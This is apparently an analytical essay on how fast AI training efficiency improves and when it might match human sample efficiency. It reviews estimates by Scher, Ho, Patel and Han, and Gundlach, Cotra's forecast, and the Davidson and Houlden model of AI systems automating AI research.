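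The individual lines ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year. The steepest began with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in methods. A commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold per year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable.

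They disagreed less about the future. Scher predicted that within a year some developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, with 20 times less training compute. The commenter predicted about 13 times less.

Part of this reduction comes from moving computation from training to inference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of the company's best comparable model from seven and a half months earlier, and outscored it. But it reasons at length before answering, and Scher found that it costs more to run. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on the tests in the index, which would make catch-up look faster than it is.

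A more recent estimate is much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Together, the improvements in methods and text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 1.57 a year.

| Source | Period | What the researchers compared | Gain per year | Interval |
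|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image networks trained to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction errors of language models | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64, as revised |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Recent models | Capability on 38 tests | About 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute used to reach each score | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 around his estimate of 20 |
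| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small models trained with each year's methods and text | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Patel and Han's narrow interval covers only the noise in their own experiment and leaves out the uncertainty about whether large models would show the same gains. Ho's current guess, in the Epoch AI review, is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from later training such as reinforcement learning, which his 2024 estimate left out. He estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-time gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

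### Which changes brought the gains

If training efficiency improved tenfold every year, it would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that the two models' designs don't look a million times different.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computation needed by less than half. The paper also compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text in order and has to carry what it needs forward in a limited memory, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in its input.

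At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. The researchers then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested:

7.9 × 2 (partial activation) × 3 (better text) × 1.6 (better tokenizers) ≈ 76

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and partial activation means using only some of a network's parameters on each token. The total is almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

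Scale could account for most of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformers' advantage grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. The table shows the breakdown for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10^22 FLOP.

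| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row covers the switch from an earlier scaling law. Developers who followed that law spent too much of their compute on larger models and too little on more text. This made little difference for small models but wasted more compute as models grew.

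A gain of 3,360-fold over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, but this figure depends on extrapolating far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters. Commenting on an earlier version of the paper, which gave 2.23-fold a year, Ho described extrapolating the results across five orders of magnitude of compute as heroic. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and similar effort might have made large LSTMs more efficient. The ranking of the changes is more certain than the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling trends by 25% in either direction, the two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain.

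If the gain grows with compute, the measured rate depends on which old method the researchers choose for comparison. Suppose a developer trains larger transformers every year and adds partial activation, which always halves the computation. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, but the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year because the models are getting larger, even if nobody invents anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as training compute allows.

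The 22,000-fold figure estimates how much extra computation an obsolete method would need today. Approaching the efficiency of human learning requires better methods than the current ones, and a growing lead over LSTMs doesn't show how quickly researchers are finding them. The breakdown is still encouraging, because it shows that one new type of network can change how error falls with computation and cut the computation needed at large scale by a factor of several hundred. But inventions as large as the transformer are rare, and a smooth yearly rate is little help in predicting when the next will arrive.

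Such inventions may also be hard to recognise. A method that helps only in large models can look mediocre in a small-scale test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which describes a literature review and small experiments by a University of Chicago team, finds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

Scale explains catch-up progress less well. Scher compared models that developers had actually trained, nearly all of them transformers, and found that later models reached the same scores with less computation. Ho notes that capabilities also improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale.

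### Better learners or better data

Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and methods. They trained models on combinations of methods and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. The earliest method was GPT-2's, and the latest was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on a far larger part of the web and uses a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

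At the largest scale, the newest text made training 12 times more efficient than the oldest text did, and the newest methods made it 3.7 times more efficient than the oldest methods did. Over six years, this means efficiency grew about 1.5 times a year from better text and 1.24 times a year from better methods. If the two gains were independent, together they would have made training 44 times more efficient, but the combined rate of 1.57 times a year gives only 15 times over the same period. The gains therefore overlap here too, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

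Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 times over eleven years at small scale, which is also about 1.2 times a year. The two experiments cover different years and measure performance differently, but in both, changes to networks and training procedures saved little computation in small models.

The result for data may not hold at the scale of leading models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text does it more harm. For a very large model, strict filtering can leave too little text, and repeating what remains works less well than using a bigger, messier collection. The ranking of datasets also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist of questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han add that many new methods were valuable mainly because they made huge training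 runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits.

Other evidence also suggests that data matters a great deal. Ho cites Beren Millidge, who points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies also spend heavily on training data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also describes signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, through reinforcement learning and changes in network design.

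Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, further complicates the count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT but needed only 3% as much training compute. Because DistilBERT learned from BERT, producing the first such model took 103% of BERT's compute, including BERT's own training. Developers who already have BERT get the more than thirtyfold saving, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn with as little compute without a stronger one to copy.

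Better text and better learning methods both reduce training compute, so both could bring it closer to 10^24 FLOP. Human learning is evidence that a much better learner is possible, but not that developers can keep improving text at the same rate. Most of the newer collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web archive. If most past gains came from filtering that archive, they are weak evidence of how fast learning methods are approaching human efficiency.

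Whether sample efficiency has improved is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis attributes 17% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, and only 2% to more efficient use of parameters. The rest came from larger models and more text. But their method can't separate the effect of better learning from that of better text, and Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed which of the two efficiency gains contributed more.

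The clearest evidence of improvement comes from outside language. In Hernandez and Brown's experiment, every network learned from the same photographs, so better data can't explain why EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet. EfficientNet still needed the same set of distinct photographs. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Florian Dorner of programs that learn video games and simulated movement by trial and error. The amount of practice they needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. These programs generate their own experience, so better training text can't explain the gain. Part of it came from programs that learn a model of the game, as EfficientZero does, so the compute needed may not have fallen as much as the practice.

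### Cotra's rate in hindsight

Hernandez and Brown's study was the main evidence on algorithmic progress in Cotra's 2020 forecast. The study found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, but Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years, which means efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. She chose a slower rate because image recognition has clear tests that many researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need advances on several partly separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other main part.

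*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a review by John Crox to compare Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later figures. The forecast for physical compute below is her total divided by her rate of algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
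| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over ten years, an improvement rate of 1.3 times per year compounds to a 14-fold gain, and a rate of 3 times per year compounds to a 59,000-fold gain. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the date became 2030. That date is an unconfirmed model output and relies on the disputed estimate of a threefold efficiency gain per year.

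According to the retrospective, AlexNet was to blame because it was too easy a target. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements by 2020, while harder tasks left more room for progress. Hernandez and Brown's results only partly support this explanation, because they found faster progress in translation and games but not when the target was higher accuracy on the same images.

Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year still seems too low for her purpose, despite the doubts about where the gains came from. She was forecasting when developers would have enough effective compute, and better training text adds to that as much as better learning methods do. Gains that appear only at large scale also count while developers keep building larger models, though Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress may slow if the growth of compute does. Her rate is close to the 1.24 times a year that Patel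 and Han found for improvements in learning methods alone, measured in small models.

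## Forecasts of when research could match human learning

The simplest forecast assumes that training keeps getting more efficient at a steady rate. The time it takes to match human learning then depends only on the size of the gap and the yearly gain:

Years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly gain)

A threefold gain each year is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so closing a gap of four orders takes 4 ÷ 0.48, or about eight years. The table applies the formula to the main estimates of the yearly gain, which come from retraining old methods, fitting formulas to published results and comparing finished models.

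| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Gap of 2 orders | Gap of 4 orders | Gap of 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times | Patel and Han, learning methods alone | 21 years | 43 years | 64 years |
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, methods and text | 10 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 7.7 years |
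| 10 times | Ho's current guess | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |

Davidson and Houlden measured the gap of two to six orders of magnitude from the first AI system able to fully automate AI research, so the years needed to close it count from that system's arrival. If it arrived in 2030 and efficiency tripled every year, training would match human learning around 2038.

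The faster rates include gains from better text and from copying stronger models, which aren't evidence that learning methods are improving. The rate for learning methods alone is the most relevant one in the table, though it comes from small models. At that rate, closing the middle gap would take 43 years.

Scale is another problem for the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grew as training runs got bigger. A developer who uses better methods to shrink a run from 10^28 to 10^24 FLOP would therefore lose part of any advantage that appears only in large runs.

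Efficiency also keeps improving at a steady rate only if research effort grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort and efficiency both tripled each year, efficiency grew in proportion to effort, and a ten-thousandfold gain would require ten thousand times the effort. A company with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 10 million, and 10,000 times as much computation for experiments. No company could hire that many people, but AI systems might supply the labour.

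### When AI systems do the research

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the company's computing power stays fixed while better software makes AI systems better researchers, and they then improve the software further. "Software" means every source of progress except extra computation, including training data and the tools that surround a model.

Replacing each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Progress speeds up much less, because experiments still need computation and many researchers working at once get in each other's way. In a simple economic model, 30 times the speed makes progress 5.5 times faster and 30 times as many researchers makes it 2.8 times faster, for a combined speedup of 15 times. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates equivalent to 10 or 28 times, depending on how the interviewer asked the question.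 Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 times and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on a parameter called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. A doubling of software is an improvement that helps as much as having twice as many copies of the AI researchers. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

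Davidson and Houlden started from a measurement for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to design new methods for | 1.7 |
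| Improvements get harder to find before the simulation begins | 1.2 |

The median of 1.2 is so close to the measured value only because large guesses in opposite directions roughly cancel. The starting value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so it has a 58% chance of being above 1.

The simulation repeats one rule for each doubling of software:

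Next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much adding labour speeds up progress, with a median of 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At r = 0.6, each takes 15% longer. The value of r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the effective limit, so an explosion that starts at r = 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of the possible doublings, when r reaches 1.

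Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different parameter values. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, when better software and more computation together increased effective compute about tenfold a year.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
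| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and caution against trusting the exact numbers. Three years of progress took the field from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. An older forecast, Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, is faster. In it, hundreds of millions of AI systems could make more than five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At that rate, a four-order gap would close in under ten months.

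### How much the distance to the limit matters

Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after the first automated researcher, a range based on the gap to human learning and a list of possible improvements on the brain. Before their simulation starts, software doubles every three months and supplies half of all progress, so a year of progress at that pace corresponds to eight doublings. The table shows how many such years of progress occur in the first year of the simulation when we step through their rule with different limits on software improvement and keep the other parameters at their medians.

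| Distance to the limit | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 orders | 1.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 11 orders | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 10 years |
| 16 orders | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 15 years |

The top row assumes that human learning is the limit, meaning that nothing could improve on the brain. When r is low, the distance to the limit matters little, because progress slows long before software gets near it. When r is high, software makes most of the possible improvement within a year, so the result depends mainly on where the limit is. Ten years of progress in one year requires both a high r and a distant limit.

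By the same steps, with a gap of four orders of magnitude and a limit 11 orders away, the simulated researchers would take about ten months to match human learning if r starts at 1.2, and three and a half months if it starts at 2.4. If r starts at 0.6, they would take about a century, though in practice the company's computing power would grow in that time. All three values of r lie well inside Davidson and Houlden's range, so we can't tell from the model whether AI researchers would close the gap in months or not at all.

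In another version of the simulation, AI speeds up research gradually, beginning with systems weaker than the automated researcher. Software starts further from its limit, at 9 to 19 orders of magnitude, and r has a median of 1.7. The chance of making three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Because r also changed, the more distant limit accounts for only part of the increase.

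The rule for how r declines is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say returns might collapse far from the limit if further progress requires experiments too large for the available hardware, or might hold up until software has almost reached the limit.

### Fixed hardware and the strength of the loop

The most serious obstacle is a shortage of computation for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computation, however severe the shortage becomes. If each researcher instead needs a certain amount of computation to be useful, a thousand times more researchers would add little once they were using all the available machines. Whitfill and his colleague Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of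 labour and computation to measure how well one substitutes for the other, but their results were inconclusive. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, most of a gap of four orders of magnitude would remain.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises the related problem that some improvements work better in larger training runs, and runs can't keep growing on fixed hardware. Progress might then be half as fast, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Davidson and Houlden's median r gives 0.6, the value at which closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes a century. However, their median already includes a cut from 3 to 1.7 for much the same reason, so halving it would count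 part of the effect twice.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight other economists asked whether AI's contribution to AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues built from many tests. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each doubling also requires twice the research effort, AI has to double research productivity over those 4.5 points, or raise it by about 15% per point, to keep progress from slowing. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate that productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents became available.

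At 9%, doubling efficiency makes research only about 50% more productive, so progress would slow without more people or computation. But the estimate rests on weak data. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. The economists find such numbers hard to interpret but think the trend is clearly upward.

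Their threshold also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress, which they assume is threefold a year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, low enough that the loop already sustains itself. At sixfold the threshold is 9.4%, almost exactly the loop's estimated strength, and at 1.57-fold it is 37%. We therefore can't settle whether the loop is strong enough until researchers agree on how fast efficiency has been improving.

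In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a strong loop might improve the wrong things. The economists expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new type of network. Some of the easily checked gains are limited. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computation, total efficiency would only double. Checking whether a learning algorithm is better takes many resources, so AI research could accelerate for a while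 without getting much closer to human efficiency.

### Whether data-hungry systems could find a better learner

AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether systems that lack human sample efficiency can do the research needed to reach it. He leaves the question for a later essay, but he thinks people reason clumsily about it, either by dismissing the idea that AI will speed up its own progress or by assuming that the speedup will produce something godlike.

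His doubt is reasonable because experience is scarce in research. Present systems know today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, none of which exist for a newly invented method. Forethought calls the resulting handicap a "paradigm tax", meaning that a system might match human researchers on the methods it learned about in training but fall behind them on the methods it invents. Adding a paper about the invention to the next model's training text would help only a little, since current models need to see an idea in many contexts before they can use it well.

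Forethought nevertheless expects AI systems that do research to work around this disadvantage. They could generate many worked examples, improve how models learn from their current input, or have thousands of copies practise a new technique at once. Forethought also expects human researchers to keep doing the parts of the work for which there is little data, even when AI systems alone could make as much progress as people alone. At that point, AI and people together might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone, which would make software progress roughly three times faster.

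Data quality is another difficulty. Filtering text and paying experts to write solutions both rely on existing human skill. Once systems surpass the best experts, developers must create better examples than any that exist. They can do this when a solution is easier to check than to find, or by letting a model think for a long time and training the next model on the result, but both methods use scarce computation.

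Forethought argues that these difficulties delay an explosion but don't prevent it from accelerating. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and the next step one month. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, which is still much faster. This holds only if the slowdown is about the same at every step. If data became harder to produce with each generation, the second step could take longer than the first.

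Forethought sees four ways to match human sample efficiency:

- **Training from scratch.** Researchers find a better learning algorithm, with human learning as evidence that one exists. Forethought is "overall unsure" that this will happen, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far.
- **In-context learning.** A model learns a job from its current input alone. Forethought thinks this would require models to remember and reason in an internal code instead of words.
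- **Artificial data.** A model turns a little real experience into many practice problems or simulations.
- **A new approach.** AI researchers search for alternatives to present deep learning, many at a time.

Forethought thinks some combination of these routes will probably work. But in-context learning and practice on artificial data could make a system as sample-efficient as a person while using far more computation. Only the other two routes involve changing the learning method, and a new method could still need much more computation than the brain's. A forecast of human-level sample efficiency is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast that training compute will fall to 10^24 FLOP.

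The case for the first route is stronger on whether an algorithm developed on computer tasks would work in the physical world, which critics doubt. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks don't. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning is the best example, since evolution selected it for survival in the wild and it also lets people learn physics. AI researchers could test transfer by, for instance, developing a method on mathematics and code and then trying it on accounting software and a large online game.

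With such an algorithm, the remaining data would be quick to collect. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though it acknowledges that companies may refuse to share their data.

### A single discovery

Both extrapolation and the Davidson and Houlden model treat progress as a series of small gains. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes works out what would follow if matching human learning instead depended on one discovery. He assumes that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has found yet. He says he doesn't "exactly believe" these assumptions, and he offers no evidence for them in the essay.

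If they hold, the amount of computation needed to train today's networks doesn't indicate how much the new algorithm would need. Training could require far more than 10^24 FLOP for decades, then less than that soon after the discovery. Byrnes thinks a well-engineered version would need less computation than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, since engineers could implement the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop. A simulation has to compute every neuron and connection, but a programmer who understands the circuit can replace it with a single sine function.

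Byrnes also rejects Cotra's thousandfold allowance for the inefficiency of human engineering, because Carlsmith's figure already describes the brain's work in terms of computer operations. By Byrnes's rough figures, a computer from about 2021 performing 10^15 FLOP/s would use 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The computer would already use ten thousand times as much power as the brain, so a further factor of a thousand would count the engineers' inefficiency twice.

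Byrnes expects a new algorithm to take three to six years to go from discovery to a finished system. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, while engineers built new chips and programming tools, but much of that equipment and expertise would carry over. Training could take much less than a human lifetime. AlphaStar's training used 10^23 FLOP over 14 days, so 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days at the same rate, provided that the new algorithm can run on as many processors at once. Byrnes considers it plausible, meaning a probability above 25%, that widely used systems would follow the discovery in under ten years and cost less than $10 million each to train.

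Nobody can predict the date of the discovery itself by extrapolating a trend. If researchers had, for illustration, a 5% chance of finding the algorithm in any year, they would have a 40% chance of finding it within ten years, whether or not ordinary methods improved in the meantime. AI systems that searched eight times as fast would do ten years' worth of searching in 15 months, but a forecaster would still need to know the original annual chance of success.

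Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks forecasters can't know when research will match human learning. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988, in which Hans Moravec predicts human-level AI for around 2010 and Yudkowsky objects that this sounds very difficult to predict. Yudkowsky accepts the human brain as an existence proof and concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem eventually, but he denies that this helps predict the date. People foresaw nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He also argues that a calculation based on known methods gives at best a loose upper limit on the time required, because people keep looking for new approaches and will probably find a faster one first.

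*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this objection with later events. As of early 2026, no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable. Reasoning models, which arrived around 2024, were the closest to an exception. The retrospective still credits his broader argument that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. In its view, deep learning is succeeding quickly.

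That verdict concerns how soon AI becomes powerful, and powerful systems can come from enormous training runs, so it doesn't show that deep learning will reach human efficiency without a major discovery. Gundlach and colleagues found that a single change of network type produced most of the past gain in efficiency, which gives some support to Byrnes and Yudkowsky on this point.

### If scaling gets there first

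Companies may build transformative AI without matching the efficiency of human learning. Patel points out that nobody could employ a person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent developer, whereas an AI company can spread the cost of such training over billions of uses. Some office tasks are common enough for companies to collect data on them. Patel expects AI to have more difficulty with jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

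The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, arguing that language models would transform the world even if they stayed near their present level and never learned to accumulate experience on the job, because people would build their work around what the models can do. If he is right, a forecast of when training reaches human efficiency is little help in predicting when AI will first transform the economy. The forecast would still matter for estimating how many organisations could afford to train such systems afterwards, and a great many could if training took 10^24 FLOP.

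### Current work on the gap

Public contests give a small-scale view of research on both kinds of efficiency. The NanoGPT speedrun asks entrants to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain is about 350 such steps:

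350 × 16 hours = 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person

If ideas stayed that easy to find, a ten-thousandfold gain would take one person about seven and a half years. It should take longer, because people tend to find the easiest ideas first. Part of the speed-up may also come from using the chips better, which doesn't reduce the number of FLOP.

METR then gave six AI models the same task, with a budget of up to $10,000, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The models made only small contributions. This fits a widespread view among researchers, described in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), that AI agents can now contribute to research on their own but find only the easy improvements. Few of those are left in a contest that people have worked on for a long time, so the result probably understates what AI could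 do on a fresh problem. The contest is still a fair test of whether AI could help match human learning, because that depends on finding improvements after the easy ones have run out.

Q Labs claims that its Slowrun contest produced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Even if the full gain applied to leading models, Patel's figures imply that they would still need 5,000 to 50,000 times as much text as a person.
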